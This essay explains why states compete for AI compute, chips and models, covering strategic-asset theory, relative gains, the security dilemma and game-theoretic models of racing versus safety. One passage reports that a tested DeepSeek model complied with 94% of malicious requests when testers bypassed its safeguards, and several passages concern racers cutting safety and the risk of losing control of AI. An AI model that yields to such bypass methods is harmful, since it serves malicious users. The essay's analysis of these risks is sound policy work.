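# Why countries compete for relative advantage in strategic AI assets

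## Strategic AI assets and the logic of rivalry

A strategic AI asset is an input to artificial intelligence, or a capability built with it, that affects a state's power relative to its rivals so much that markets alone will not adequately provide or protect it. The usual examples are advanced chips, the machines that make them and the models trained on them. Governments subsidise these assets at home, restrict their sale abroad and try to attract the people who know how to build them. The United States and China do so on the largest scale, each with the other in mind. Scholars of economics and international relations worked out much of the reasoning behind such policies long before governments applied it to AI, in debates about trade, navies and nuclear arms.

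### What states compete over

Much of the competition is over compute, the processing power that developers use to train and run AI models. *Compute is a Strategic Resource*, an essay from the think tank Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, cites estimates from the research group Epoch AI that the United States has about 75% of the world's AI supercomputing capacity, China 15% and the European Union 5%. The estimates date from 2025 at the latest, so the shares may have changed since.

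The supply chain behind the data centres is even more concentrated. By the same essay's account, the American company Nvidia had 80 to 95% of the market for AI chips. Nvidia designs its chips, and the Taiwanese company TSMC manufactures them. TSMC makes an estimated 90% of all leading-edge logic chips (the kind that calculate rather than store data). To do so, it relies on extreme ultraviolet lithography machines, which print the finest circuit patterns onto silicon and are made only by ASML, a Dutch company. The United States owns most of the computing power and designs most of the chips, but it depends on Dutch machines and on manufacturing in Taiwan, which China claims.

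Different countries control different AI inputs. Data centres need a lot of electricity, and China generates more of it than any other country. China also refines most of the world's gallium and rare earths, which electronics makers need. Skilled researchers work mainly for American companies, though many of them grew up in China or India, and a country that attracts them benefits from education that another country paid for. Model weights are the numbers a model learns in training, and anyone who has a copy of them has the model. The leading American developers keep the weights of their strongest models secret, while several Chinese developers publish theirs for anyone to download.

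### When an asset is strategic

Importance alone gives a government no reason to step in. Every country needs wheat, and markets supply it. Ding and Dafoe (2021), in *The Logic of Strategic Assets*, tried to say what has to be true of a good or a technology before the highest levels of a state should attend to it. Their answer is a product of three factors:

strategic level = importance × externality × nationalization

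Importance is the asset's economic or military usefulness. An externality is a cost or benefit that falls on people outside a transaction, so the buyer and seller ignore it. For example, a company that pays for basic research captures only part of the research's value to the country, so it does too little. Ding and Dafoe extend the idea to armed services, since a navy has no more reason than a company to count benefits that go to others. Nationalization is the degree to which the externality stays with one nation and does not reach its rivals; the term does not refer to state ownership here. Ding and Dafoe call an externality that stays with one nation rivalrous.

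Because the factors multiply, a score near zero on any of them makes the overall score low. Infantry platoons need the M240 machine gun, but most countries can easily build or buy machine guns, so there is no externality for a government to correct. Fundamental medical research has large externalities, but they spread to allies and rivals alike, so it scores low on nationalization. Even nuclear weapons may score low, because the states that have them already take full account of their effects. By the same reasoning as for medical research, published model weights should score low on nationalization, since rivals can download them too.

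Ding and Dafoe describe three ways in which a rivalrous externality arises. One is the cumulative logic, under which whoever is already ahead gains further advantages, because costs fall with scale and skill comes with practice. Their example is aircraft engines, where government-funded Chinese defence firms still trailed the top producers when Ding and Dafoe wrote. In AI, they point to the big data platforms, where more users bring more data, which improves the models and attracts still more users.

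The infrastructure logic concerns technologies that strengthen a whole economy or military while the inventor captures only a fraction of the benefit. Between 1850 and 1890, American railways let workers move, factories grow and perishable food travel, but railway companies could not charge for all of these benefits. Ding and Dafoe apply this logic to AI itself, which they regard as a general-purpose technology like electricity. They think the infrastructure logic matters most for AI, although dependence on foreign suppliers gets most of the attention.

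The third logic, dependence, applies when an essential good has so few suppliers and substitutes that an adversary could cut it off, and when individual buyers do not account for the harm a cut-off would do to the nation. Chile produced almost 80% of the world's nitrates before the First World War. Germany needed them for explosives, and the British blockade stopped the shipments. Germany might have lost the war much earlier if its chemists had not developed synthetic nitrogen. Advanced chips are the obvious counterpart in AI.

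An asset can follow several logics at once. Chips, like oil, follow all of them because few firms can afford to make them, they raise productivity across the electronics industry, and armies and companies depend on a handful of plants. The logics can also conflict. When Churchill considered converting the Royal Navy from coal to oil, the change would have given the fleet more speed and range, but it would also have made Britain rely on distant countries for fuel when it had plenty of its own coal.

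Governments have often got these judgements wrong. In the 1980s and early 1990s, alarmed by Japan, the American government and industry produced dozens of lists of critical technologies, most of them based on little or no theory of what made a technology critical. Officials worried about a "high-tech" trade deficit of $17 billion over 1985–1988. When analysts counted high-tech products instead of high-tech industries, the deficit became a surplus of $3.5 billion, because the industry category had included weighing scales and cash registers. Officials overlooked rayon until November 1988, when an American clothing supplier called Avtex announced that it was closing and the armed forces discovered that it was the only producer of a rayon fibre they needed for missiles and rockets. Ding and Dafoe offer such cases as illustrations and do not claim to have shown that countries which apply their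 test become richer or stronger. They also warn that a high score does not by itself justify industrial policy, since governments can waste more than the market failure costs.

IAPS likens compute to oil because both are scarce, controllable, concentrated and valuable for wealth and war. It also notes that OpenAI was spending nearly ten times as much on compute as on salaries. This spending is evidence of compute's importance but not of an externality, because companies that spend so heavily are hardly neglecting the asset. The externality that the test requires must come mainly from the concentration of supply. A company that orders its chips from Taiwan does not bear all the losses its country would suffer if deliveries stopped.

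People disagree more about how long compute gives one nation an advantage over another. After the Chinese company DeepSeek released its R1 model in January 2025, John Villasenor argued in a Brookings Institution article, quoted by IAPS, that American chip controls had taught Chinese developers to train models with less computing power. Once China could make its own advanced chips, he wrote, it would have both the capacity and the efficient methods. IAPS answers that if scarcity were really an advantage, countries would tax imports of AI chips and companies would sell off their chips, but both were buying them. It adds that developers use more efficient methods to train larger models, not to get by with fewer chips. This is a good answer to the claim that a country gains by having less compute, but a weaker answer to the milder claim that efficient methods shrink the gap produced by a given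 lead in chips.

Chipmaking equipment raises a different dispute, about which logic should guide policy. American firms held around half of the world market when Ding and Dafoe wrote. Under the dependency logic, that share gives the United States leverage, and in 2019 the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, an American advisory body, recommended that the government keep using export controls to protect it. Under the cumulative logic, an equipment maker stays ahead by selling as widely as it can, and the Chinese orders that an American firm gives up may go to European and Japanese competitors. The formula scores the equipment highly under either logic but does not determine whether to sell it. That decision depends partly on whether withholding the equipment secures a lead in practice.

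### Relative gains

The nationalization factor presupposes that a state cares about how its gains compare with a rival's, not only about the gains themselves. Suppose a deal would give state A a gain of 4 and state B a gain of 6. If A cares only about its own gain, it accepts. Now suppose that A values its own gain minus k times B's, where k measures how much B's success bothers A. The deal is then worth 4 − 6k to A, and A refuses it when k exceeds 2/3. If both states have a k of 1, the deal is worth −2 to A and +2 to B, and no deal could benefit both, because whatever one state gains in value, the other loses.

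Joseph Grieco, a realist, gave this idea its best-known modern form. Realists start from anarchy, the absence of any authority above states, and expect states to look first to their own security. In *Anarchy and the limits of cooperation* (1988), Grieco argued that liberal scholars, who thought international institutions could overcome the obstacles to cooperation, had misunderstood the effects of anarchy. A partner's larger gain may turn into power, so a state will forgo even large gains if it expects the partner to gain more. Grieco's formula takes the state's own gain and subtracts k times the gap between the two gains, rather than k times the rival's gain. For the deal above, that gives 4 − 2k, so A refuses when k exceeds 2. The two formulas differ only in scale, since a weight of 2 on the gap is equivalent to a weight of 2/3 on B's gain.

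Lieshout (1992), in *Neo-institutional realism*, used Grieco's own formula to argue against him. If a state expects to gain 25 from a deal that brings its partner 60, and k is 0.7, the deal is worth 25 − 0.7 × 35 = 0.5 to the state. The state therefore accepts, although its partner gains more than twice as much. Lieshout's other objection, that Grieco counts gains without asking what would happen if there were no deal, seems more serious. A state that faces destruction by a common enemy will accept an ally that gains more from the alliance than it does.

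In *Relative Gains and the Pattern of International Cooperation*, Duncan Snidal (1991) accepted that states may seek relative gains, but showed that the effect, though considerable between two states, weakens as the number of competitors rises. A rough calculation illustrates this. Suppose a rival C takes no part in the deal, and A compares itself with the average of B and C. B gains 6 and C gains nothing, which averages 3, so A now refuses only when k exceeds 4/3. It therefore matters a good deal whether AI has two serious contenders or several.

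Robert Powell objected that realists and liberals explained what states do by giving them different preferences. In *Absolute and Relative Gains in International Relations Theory*, Powell (1991) built a model that instead explains their behavior by the constraints they face. A state that cares only about its own welfare should still reject the deal of 4 and 6 if B could use the difference to seize something from it next year, and should accept if B could not. On this view, a theory should explain the value of k instead of assuming it.

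Grieco, Powell and Snidal (1993) then debated the question directly in *The Relative-Gains Problem for International Cooperation*. Grieco complained that Snidal's assumptions let him avoid the realist case, and that Powell's model, though constructive, left out other reasons why states are sensitive to gaps. Snidal offered a further proof that his result about the number of states did not depend on the assumptions Grieco disliked, but the three did not settle the dispute. A political scientist's blog post, *'Absolute Gains or Relative Gains' Kind of Misses the Point* (2024), goes further than Powell and dismisses the dispute as one about assumptions that no evidence could resolve. It adds that when two states bargain over a fixed thing, such as territory, a better share for one means a worse share for the other, whatever either prefers. This holds for a fixed stock of chips, but less well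 for scientific knowledge, which both sides can use at once.

Powell's version is the one that helps most with AI, because it directs attention to circumstances, and circumstances differ between technologies and can change.

### The security dilemma

Jervis (1978) had described the most important of those circumstances more than a decade earlier, in *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma*. He shows how states that are content with what they have can still end up arming against each other, because many of the steps a state takes for its own safety make others less safe. Britain, for example, needed a navy strong enough to keep its shipping lanes open. Any such navy could also raid other countries' coasts and cut off their trade and colonies, so it threatened them whether or not Britain meant it to. When other states arm in response, each side sees the other's response as a threat.

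How badly this works out depends on two conditions. One is whether offence or defence has the advantage. Jervis asks whether it takes more or less than a dollar of defence to offset a dollar the other side spends on attack, and whether, with existing forces, it is better to strike first or to wait. If it takes less than a dollar, a state can answer a rival's build-up with a smaller one of its own, the rival's next answer is smaller again, and the spiral ends. If it is better to strike first, even a state content with the status quo feels pressure to strike in a crisis.

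The other condition is whether anyone can tell offensive arms from defensive ones. Where they can, a state may buy only the defensive sort and so show that it means no harm, and a state that starts buying the offensive sort gives warning. Jervis combines the conditions into four possible worlds:

| | Offence has the advantage | Defence has the advantage |
|---|---|---|
| **Offensive and defensive arms look alike** | Doubly dangerous: contented states behave like aggressors | A security dilemma, but states can often find compatible policies |
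| **Offensive and defensive arms look different** | No security dilemma, but aggression is possible; states get warning | Doubly stable |

Europe before 1914 came close to the most dangerous of these worlds, largely by mistake. Statesmen had seen Bismarck win quick, easy wars, concluded that attacking worked, and based their policy on that belief. Trenches and machine guns then gave the defence an overwhelming advantage. Had the governments known this beforehand, Jervis writes, they would have rushed for their own trenches rather than the enemy's territory. No defence works against nuclear weapons, but because the attacker would be destroyed in turn, Jervis counts the result as equivalent to an advantage for defence, provided that each side's weapons can survive a first strike.

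Both conditions are hard to judge for AI. Ding and Dafoe quote the political scientist Michael Horowitz, who thinks AI is more like the internal combustion engine or electricity than a weapon. If he is right, arms and peaceful equipment will be hard to tell apart. A model that finds flaws in software can be used to repair them or to exploit them, and a data centre looks the same from outside whether it trains military or civilian models. Whether offence has the advantage probably varies between uses of AI, and states can misjudge it, as the European powers did in 1914 when they overestimated the advantage of attacking.

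### Three games of racing and restraint

In the simplest game-theoretic model, two states each decide whether to race or hold back, and the outcome for each depends on both decisions. The central idea is the Nash equilibrium, a set of choices in which neither state can gain by changing only its own choice. An equilibrium need not be good for either state.

In the tables below, 4 is a player's best outcome and 1 its worst, with A's number first.

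The prisoner's dilemma:

| | B holds back | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A holds back** | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| **A races** | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

Suppose two countries, A and B, each choose whether to race for a strategic AI asset or hold back. If B holds back, A gets a payoff of 4 by racing and 3 by holding back. If B races, A gets 2 by racing and 1 by holding back. A therefore does better by racing whatever B does, and the same is true for B. The only equilibrium is for both to race and get 2 each, although both would get 3 if they both held back.

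Playing more than once can change this, but does not always. In the blog post on relative gains, mutual cooperation costs each player 1 per round and mutual defection costs each 5. Over three rounds, each player loses 3 if both cooperate and 15 if both defect, and the equilibrium is still mutual defection. Jervis argues that if the game repeats indefinitely, racing is no longer the only rational choice, because each player would give up the power to defect if the other did too. According to the post, if one side can eliminate the other, there is no next round and the game was never a prisoner's dilemma, which matters for anyone who expects AI to bring a decisive victory.

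The stag hunt takes its name from a story of Rousseau's, in which hunters can catch a stag only if all of them stay at their posts, while any one of them can leave to chase a rabbit:

| | B holds back | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A holds back** | 4, 4 | 1, 3 |
| **A races** | 3, 1 | 2, 2 |

Mutual restraint is now both players' first choice and also an equilibrium, since a player who abandons it drops from 4 to 3. Mutual racing is an equilibrium too, because if B races, A gets 2 by racing and only 1 by holding back. The outcome depends on what each player expects the other to do. If the numbers measure real value and not just rank, A should hold back when it thinks B is more likely than not to do the same. But if holding back alone is a catastrophe, worth −8 instead of 1, A needs to be about 91% sure that B will hold back. Jervis thinks this fear of being exploited is the strongest driver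 of the security dilemma, and he expects cooperation to become more likely when states could withstand being cheated.

In deadlock both players prefer mutual racing to mutual restraint:

| | B holds back | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A holds back** | 2, 2 | 1, 4 |
| **A races** | 4, 1 | 3, 3 |

As in the prisoner's dilemma, each player races whatever the other does, so the only equilibrium is that both race. But here neither player would prefer that both hold back, so no treaty could make both better off.

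These games are more closely related than they look. Bruns (2018) describes how changes in the ranking of outcomes can turn a prisoner's dilemma into a stag hunt. Concern for relative gains can have the opposite effect. If that concern is represented by subtracting k times the rival's payoff from each player's own, mutual restraint in the stag hunt is worth 4 − 4k, and racing against a rival that holds back is worth 3 − k. Once k passes 1/3, each player prefers racing alone to mutual restraint, and the stag hunt becomes a prisoner's dilemma. Once k passes 1, both players prefer mutual racing to mutual restraint, and the game becomes deadlock. The first threshold rises with the value of mutual restraint. If mutual restraint were worth 10 to each player instead of 4, k would have to pass 7/9 before either preferred to race alone.

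In all three tables, racing alone is better than racing together, which is better than holding back alone. Only the rank of mutual restraint differs. It comes first in the stag hunt, second in the prisoner's dilemma and third in deadlock. Writers on AI disagree about this ranking. Mutual restraint is also the easiest outcome to leave out. Jervis reprints a 1903 British army memorandum on whether to build a railway towards Seistan, near the border between Persia and Afghanistan. The memorandum considers what would happen if only Britain built, if only Russia built, and if both did. It concludes that building was on balance the better choice, but does not mention the possibility that neither country would build.

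## The case for racing to stay ahead

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made the best-known early case for racing in his June 2024 essay *Situational Awareness*. In its chapter *The Free World Must Prevail*, he wrote that superintelligence, AI that greatly exceeds humans in nearly all cognitive work, was a matter of national security and that "the United States must win". A year later the Trump administration used similar language. The full title of the White House's *America's AI Action Plan* (2025) begins with "Winning the Race", and in its epigraph Trump calls for "unquestioned and unchallenged global technological dominance". Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, also wants the United States to stay ahead of China, although in September 2026 he called on the industry to slow down.

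Supporters of racing give four reasons for wanting a lead. It could bring a decisive military advantage, it could compound once AI speeds up AI research, it lets the leader set standards and win markets, and it gives the leader time to work on safety. These reasons rest on different premises, so a reader can accept one and reject the others.

### Military advantage

Aschenbrenner's historical example is the Gulf War of 1991. Iraq had the fourth-largest army in the world and plenty of time to dig in, and the American-led coalition had no real advantage in numbers. The coalition still won the ground war in 100 hours. It lost 292 people and 31 tanks, while Iraq lost between 20,000 and 50,000 people and more than 3,000 tanks. Aschenbrenner attributes this to the coalition's lead of 20 to 30 years in technology such as guided munitions, stealth and sensors.

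He thinks AI could open a gap of that size quickly. He expects billions of automated scientists to make a century of military progress in less than a decade. At that rate, each year of lead is worth at least ten years of ordinary progress, so a lead of two or three years would match the coalition's advantage over Iraq. He believes such a lead would defeat even nuclear deterrence, because better sensors could find submarines and mobile launchers, tiny drones could sabotage nuclear forces, and robot factories could build thousands of interceptors for each missile. Amodei's *Policy on the AI Exponential* compares a nation three years behind in AI to medieval swordsmen facing marines from the Second World War.

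This argument holds only if AI accelerates weapons research about as much as Aschenbrenner expects, the leader turns the new designs into working weapons before its rival catches up, and the rival has no adequate deterrent in the meantime. The Gulf War supports only the claim that a large technological gap can decide a war. The coalition had already built its weapons and trained people to use them, whereas a lead in AI models starts out as a lead in software. Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, asks how a marginal advantage in models would become military domination when manufacturing, energy, minerals and logistics matter too. Aschenbrenner argues that robots would also expand the factories, and suggests that superhuman hacking might shut down an older military without new factories. He gives no evidence that hacking would disable nuclear forces.

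How alarming a decisive advantage is also depends on who holds it. Aschenbrenner fears that a dictator with obedient robotic police and soldiers could never be overthrown. In an essay quoted in Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026), Amodei described China as the country most likely to surpass the United States in AI and wrote that "AI-enabled authoritarianism terrifies me". *AI and nationalism are a deadly combination* notes that Amodei thinks the Chinese people themselves would suffer most, and objects that authoritarian rule at home does not make a country a threat to others. The objection is fair, but Aschenbrenner admits that he does not know the Chinese leadership's intentions, and on a realist view of rivalry his argument does not depend on them.

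### Gains that compound

Developers already use AI models to help build the next ones. Anthropic's *2028* (2026) argues that this will turn an advantage in compute into a lasting lead. More compute allows more experiments, which produce better algorithms, and as models do more of the research, better models find improvements faster. This is a version of Ding and Dafoe's cumulative logic. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) reports that AI has advanced much faster since about the summer of 2026, mainly because models are helping to build their successors. He is well placed to know, though he is describing his own industry.

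A lead of fixed length gives a country a larger advantage in capability as progress speeds up. Suppose two countries follow the same path, one six months behind the other. If capability doubles every year, the leader's AI is about 1.4 times as capable as the follower's. If it doubles every three months, the leader's AI is four times as capable. This is why Aschenbrenner thinks a lead of mere months might be decisive during an "intelligence explosion", the rapid burst of progress he expects once AI can do AI research. Without such a burst, a two-month lead would be worth only a couple of years of ordinary military progress, far less than the coalition's advantage over Iraq.

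In this example, however, the follower always stays six months behind. To lengthen its lead, the leader must either have more inputs than the follower or keep its discoveries to itself. In May 2026 Anthropic estimated that American systems were at least several months ahead of Chinese ones. It hopes for a lead of 12 to 24 months, which depends on restricting China's access to chips and stopping unauthorised distillation, in which one developer trains a model on the outputs of another's.

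Keeping discoveries secret may be the hardest part of staying ahead. Aschenbrenner thought in 2024 that security at American AI companies was so poor that China could easily steal their key algorithms, since someone could explain the essentials in an hour-long call. If spies copied the weights of an automated AI researcher, China could start its own intelligence explosion, and it might reach superintelligence first by taking fewer precautions. He therefore wanted much tighter security at the companies. *Aschenbrenner's Receipts*, Dubach's later check of his forecasts, finds that commercial deals and looser export controls diverged from the security response he had expected.

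*Anthropic's Dogma on US-China AI Competition*, from Jeffrey Ding's newsletter ChinAI, disputes Anthropic's assumption that the competition will be decided within a couple of years. Ding co-wrote *The Logic of Strategic Assets*. In January 2025 Amodei expected transformative AI in 2026 or 2027, but Anthropic's paper gave 2028. A slip of a year or two is weak evidence that the technology is far off. Timing still matters a great deal to Amodei's case, because he expects the American advantage in chips to fade. He told the podcast ChinaTalk in early 2025 that China would probably catch up in chipmaking within 10 to 15 years, but that this was almost irrelevant because the critical period would come by 2030 at the latest. If powerful AI arrived in 2040 instead, a lead built on chips in the 2020s might no longer exist.

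### Standards and markets

The White House puts more weight on commerce. It declares in the opening of the Action Plan, as quoted by Asia Times, that "whoever has the largest AI ecosystem will set global AI standards" and gain economic and military benefits. Secretary of State Marco Rubio said in a White House release that the plan would keep the world running on American technology. According to Anthropic, such an advantage might sustain itself because better AI makes the United States a more attractive partner, each new partner enlarges both the market for American AI and the coalition that sets the rules, and skilled people move to wherever AI is most advanced.

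None of this requires superintelligence, so the argument would hold even if AI progress were disappointing over the next decade. It does require the best models to win customers and keep them, and Anthropic itself has doubts about this. In the worse of its two scenarios for 2028, Chinese models are slightly less capable than American ones, but data centres run by Huawei and Alibaba spread through poorer countries because they are cheap and good enough. Huawei has already bid to build AI data centres for the Egyptian government, and Washington hurried to make a counter-offer, according to NDTV's *Trump Has Few Good Options To Slow China's Rise As AI Superpower*. A government that wants to win markets and set standards has to compete on price as well as capability.

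Amodei thinks this view of AI is too narrow. He regards the wish to spread American technology abroad as a habit left over from the internet and telecommunications, and believes AI will reshape strategy at least as much as nuclear weapons did. The disagreement affects policy. Trump has been open to selling China Nvidia's H200 chips, while Amodei wants the United States and its allies to deny China advanced chips. Both men say they want to stay ahead. Trump's slogan of September 2026, "whoever wins AI wins", fits either view because he did not explain what winning would mean.

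### China's reasons for catching up

In the 2017 *New Generation Artificial Intelligence Development Plan*, China's State Council called AI a new focus of international competition, admitted that China lagged in basic theory and high-end chips, and set the goal of making China the world's main centre of AI innovation by 2030. In April 2025 Xi Jinping told the Politburo that China should pursue self-reliance in AI and build hardware and software under its own control.

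Ding and Dafoe's dependence logic explains much of this. Chinese developers need chips that foreign governments can withhold, and the United States has withheld the best ones. But Beijing wanted independence before the restrictions began. Anthropic notes that Beijing launched its Made in China 2025 strategy and its national chip fund years earlier. Beijing has also given up compute now for the sake of independence. According to NDTV, it has avoided the H200 chips that Trump was willing to sell, in order to develop its own industry.

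Chinese officials and state media also object to an order in which China always comes second. In September 2026 Amodei called for an AI slowdown and asked Washington not to sell China powerful chips or chipmaking equipment. *Beijing calls Amodei's AI slowdown plan a Cold War script* (Stan, 2026) describes Beijing's response. The state-run newspaper *Global Times*, quoted in Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, accused Amodei of trying to "uphold Washington's monopolistic hegemony in cutting-edge technology" and to exclude China from the governance of AI. The Foreign Ministry's spokesperson was milder, calling for open and inclusive AI and warning against "vicious competition", according to Zee News' *Trump vs. Silicon Valley*, which also reports that Xi asked the BRICS summit for international rules based on consensus. Such rules would also appeal to a country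 in second place because the leader could not write them alone.

The American case for racing gives China equally good reasons to race. A Chinese official who believed Aschenbrenner would conclude that the United States might soon be able to destroy China's nuclear forces, that a gap of a few months might become permanent, and that China would then depend on an American promise not to interfere. In April 2026 Anthropic gave selected partners access to Claude Mythos Preview, a model unusually good at finding flaws in software. In an image much like Amodei's marines and swordsmen, a Chinese cybersecurity analyst quoted by Anthropic wrote that China was "still sharpening our swords" while the other side had suddenly mounted a Gatling gun.

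Amodei and Aschenbrenner would reply that the two sides differ because a democracy would use the power better. Many people outside China would agree. But while this is a reason to prefer an American victory, it doesn't give Chinese leaders a reason to race less.

### Buying time for safety

The argument that a lead gives developers time for safety work appeals to people who would otherwise oppose a race because they fear permanently losing control of an AI system. Aschenbrenner expects that developers will need to slow down at critical moments, perhaps by delaying for six months or by moving a large share of their compute to safety research. He writes that a country with a healthy lead could "cash in" part of it for this purpose. Amodei said on ChinaTalk that if the United States were two years ahead, it could spend six months on safety and still be 18 months ahead, but that with a two-month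 lead, the same delay would leave it four months behind.

The sum assumes that the leader will choose to give up some of its lead for safety, but there is reason to doubt this. *Trump downplays the need to check AI development* (Superville and Tang, 2026) reports that when a reporter asked Trump on 13 September 2026 whether the AI industry should slow down or face regulation, he answered that the United States was ahead of China and that "I want to keep it that way". He also said that winning would help to address the risks, so he apparently expects safety to follow victory without reducing the lead. His remarks show that a leader can treat its lead as a reason to keep going, though a later government with a longer lead might act differently.

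A lead over China also doesn't reduce competition among American companies. A Chinese developer's weakness gives OpenAI no room to slow down if Anthropic is close behind. Amodei's answer is that a law can bind all the American companies at once, whereas no authority can bind both the United States and China. But the benefit of a lead then depends on legislation, and he acknowledged in the same interview that opponents of safety laws were already arguing, correctly in his view, that China would jump ahead if America slowed down.

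This argument is also in tension with the military one, because the more decisive each month of lead is, the more a country loses by giving one up. The two arguments are compatible only if extra lead matters little beyond some point. If 12 months were enough for security, a country with a 24-month lead could use the other 12 for safety. Neither Aschenbrenner nor Amodei establishes where that point is, and in September 2026 Amodei urged democracies to keep a lead "as large as possible", which leaves no months to give up for safety.

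A lead could also provoke the follower into dangerous action. Aschenbrenner himself expects a strong temptation to disable the leader's data centres before the leader pulls away for good. A follower could also abandon its own safety work. Suppose it wants victory as much as it fears a disaster, and that cutting safety work raises the chance of a disaster by 10 percentage points. It will then cut that work if doing so raises its chance of winning by more than 10 points. Against a lead of a few months, the cut might add 20 points, but against a lead of several years it might add only one. On these assumptions, a lead is most dangerous when the follower still hopes to close it by taking risks. China may be in that position now. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official quoted by VOA, says that China remains close enough to believe it can catch up, and that this complicates talks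 on cooperation.

Aschenbrenner's reply is that the United States should build a lead so large that China gives up hope of catching up. Once an American victory was clear, he would offer China non-interference and a share of the peaceful benefits in return for accepting limits on proliferation and rules on safety. He compares this to the nuclear order, in which the United States helped other countries with civilian nuclear technology in return for joining a non-proliferation regime. That history is less encouraging than he suggests, because when the United States was the only country with the bomb, the Soviet Union rejected its plan for international control and built a bomb of its own. The Non-Proliferation Treaty opened for signature only in 1968, after five countries had tested nuclear weapons. Extending the American lead from several months to several years would also mean passing through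 the range in which China has the most to gain from taking risks.

Other defenders of a lead think that safety measures need not use up much of it. Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* estimates that the concrete demands of safety advocates would affect the race by perhaps 1 or 2%. If so, the United States can regulate its companies and stay ahead, but it also does not need a large lead to adopt ordinary safety measures. The argument for a large lead then applies only to safety measures that cause long delays.

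Amodei's strongest argument, which he made to ChinaTalk, is that if two countries are level, each has to worry both that the other will build something unsafe and that the other will dominate it. Anthropic adds that Chinese developers are less careful than American ones. Only 3 of 13 leading Chinese developers had published any safety evaluation results by 2025. An American government centre found that a DeepSeek model complied with 94% of plainly malicious requests when testers used a common method of bypassing safeguards, compared with 8% for American models. Anthropic competes with these companies, and the test measured misuse, not loss of control. Still, the figures are a reason to worry about Chinese developers leading the race if they keep their present practices.

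A lead gives a country enough time for safety work only if the lead is longer than the work takes. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei wrote that an extra year or two of work before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk of something going seriously wrong. If the American lead is still only several months, as his company estimated in May 2026, the United States would fall behind by taking that long, unless China slowed down too.

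## The case that racing is a prisoner's dilemma

If the United States can slow down safely only when China does, and China's leaders see their own position the same way, neither country slows down. People who call this a prisoner's dilemma accept much of the case for racing, including the claim that a country loses by holding back alone. But they think racing leaves both countries in more danger than if neither had raced.

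In the formal models of this idea, precautions take time, whoever finishes first wins a prize, and a disaster harms everyone, including those who took care. A racer that skips precautions gets all the extra speed but bears only part of the harm, so the rest is an externality. The models are useful for finding out what the conclusion depends on, but they can't show how likely a disaster is, because their builders choose the numbers.

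### Winning by skimping on safety

*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) credits *Racing to the Precipice*, by Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, with the first formal model of such a race. The paper first appeared in 2013 and was published in the journal *AI & Society* in 2016. In the model, several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each has a capability c and chooses a safety level s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest c − s finishes first, and only its AI matters. That AI works with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster.

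A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and another team's success at 1 − e, where e stands for enmity. At e = 0 a team doesn't care who wins, and at e = 1 a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

Suppose there are two teams, each knows the other's capability, and the leader is ahead by d (Armstrong and colleagues write Δ). If the leader chooses safety s, the follower can still win by setting its own safety just below s − d. It then gets almost s − d. If it lets the leader win, it gets s(1 − e). So the follower undercuts the leader when

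s − d > s(1 − e), which is the same as s > d/e.

The leader can work this out too, so it chooses a safety level of d/e, up to a maximum of 1. With d = 0.2 and e = 1, its safety is 0.2 and the risk of disaster is 80%. With e = 0.5, its safety is 0.4 and the risk is 60%. The follower never wins in this equilibrium, but the possibility that it might is enough to make the leader reduce safety.

Racing leaves both teams much worse off here. At e = 0.5, the leader's expected payoff is 0.4 and the follower's is 0.2. If both took full precautions, the leader would still win and get 1, and the follower would get 0.5. But the follower could then lower its safety to just under 0.8, win, and get almost 0.8, so full precautions wouldn't last.

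Strictly speaking, this isn't a prisoner's dilemma, because the leader has no wish to race if the follower holds back. The leader would win anyway, and it cuts safety only to avoid being overtaken. At e = 1 the follower gains nothing from mutual restraint, since the leader's safe victory is worth nothing to it. Such a follower would have no reason to sign a treaty that offered only a lower risk of disaster. The treaty would have to offer it a share of what the leader wins.

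Only the follower's enmity matters in the calculation, so the leader can make its own project safer by making defeat less frightening for the follower. Aschenbrenner proposes promising China non-interference, which would help if China believed the promise, but he would make the offer only once an American victory was clear.

Armstrong and colleagues also calculate the average risk when each team's capability is a random number between 0 and μ. A larger μ means that skill matters more and corner-cutting less. They consider teams that know nobody's capability, not even their own; teams that know only their own; and teams that know everyone's. In the first and simplest case, if one of n teams lowers its safety level s by a tiny amount, its chance of winning rises by that amount divided by μ, and winning instead of losing is worth s × e to it, where e is the enmity between teams. But it also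 runs the extra risk in the 1/n of cases where it would have won anyway. The two effects balance when s = μ/(en), so doubling either the number of teams or the enmity halves the safety level, unless the teams were already completely safe.

For μ = 2, their formulas give these risks of disaster:

| | No team's capability known | Each team knows its own | All capabilities known |
|---|---|---|---|
| **2 teams, e = 0.5** | 0% | 19% | 23% |
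| **2 teams, e = 1** | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| **5 teams, e = 0.5** | 20% | 44% | 45% |
| **5 teams, e = 1** | 60% | 67% | 67% |

More enmity never makes the race safer. More teams usually make it more dangerous, partly because the leader is more likely to have a close rival. An exception occurs when teams know only their own capability and μ, the importance of capability relative to risk-taking in winning the race, is large. Then only weak teams take risks, and a weak team rarely wins against many others.

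### Acceleration as a choice between two policies

In *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (2025), Abraham, Kavner and Moon of the think tank RAND model two countries that each choose between baseline and accelerated development of AGI. They define AGI as AI that can replace human thinking in most or all economic and military tasks. A country that accelerates gives less priority to reducing risk.

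Exactly one country gets AGI first and receives A, while the other receives B. If both make the same choice, each has an even chance of being first. If only one accelerates, the country that holds back is first with probability x, which is below one half. If either country accelerates, both lose c, which here stands for the shared risk, not capability.

Accelerating alone raises a country's chance of being first from 0.5 to 1 − x, and being first instead of second is worth A − B. A country therefore accelerates against a restrained rival when

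(0.5 − x)(A − B) > c.

Suppose A is 10, B is 2, x is 0.25 and c is 1. The left side is 0.25 × 8 = 2, which is greater than 1, and the expected payoffs are:

| | Country 2: baseline | Country 2: accelerated |
|---|---|---|
| **Country 1: baseline** | 6, 6 | 3, 7 |
| **Country 1: accelerated** | 7, 3 | 5, 5 |

This is a prisoner's dilemma, so both countries accelerate and get 5 when they could have had 6.

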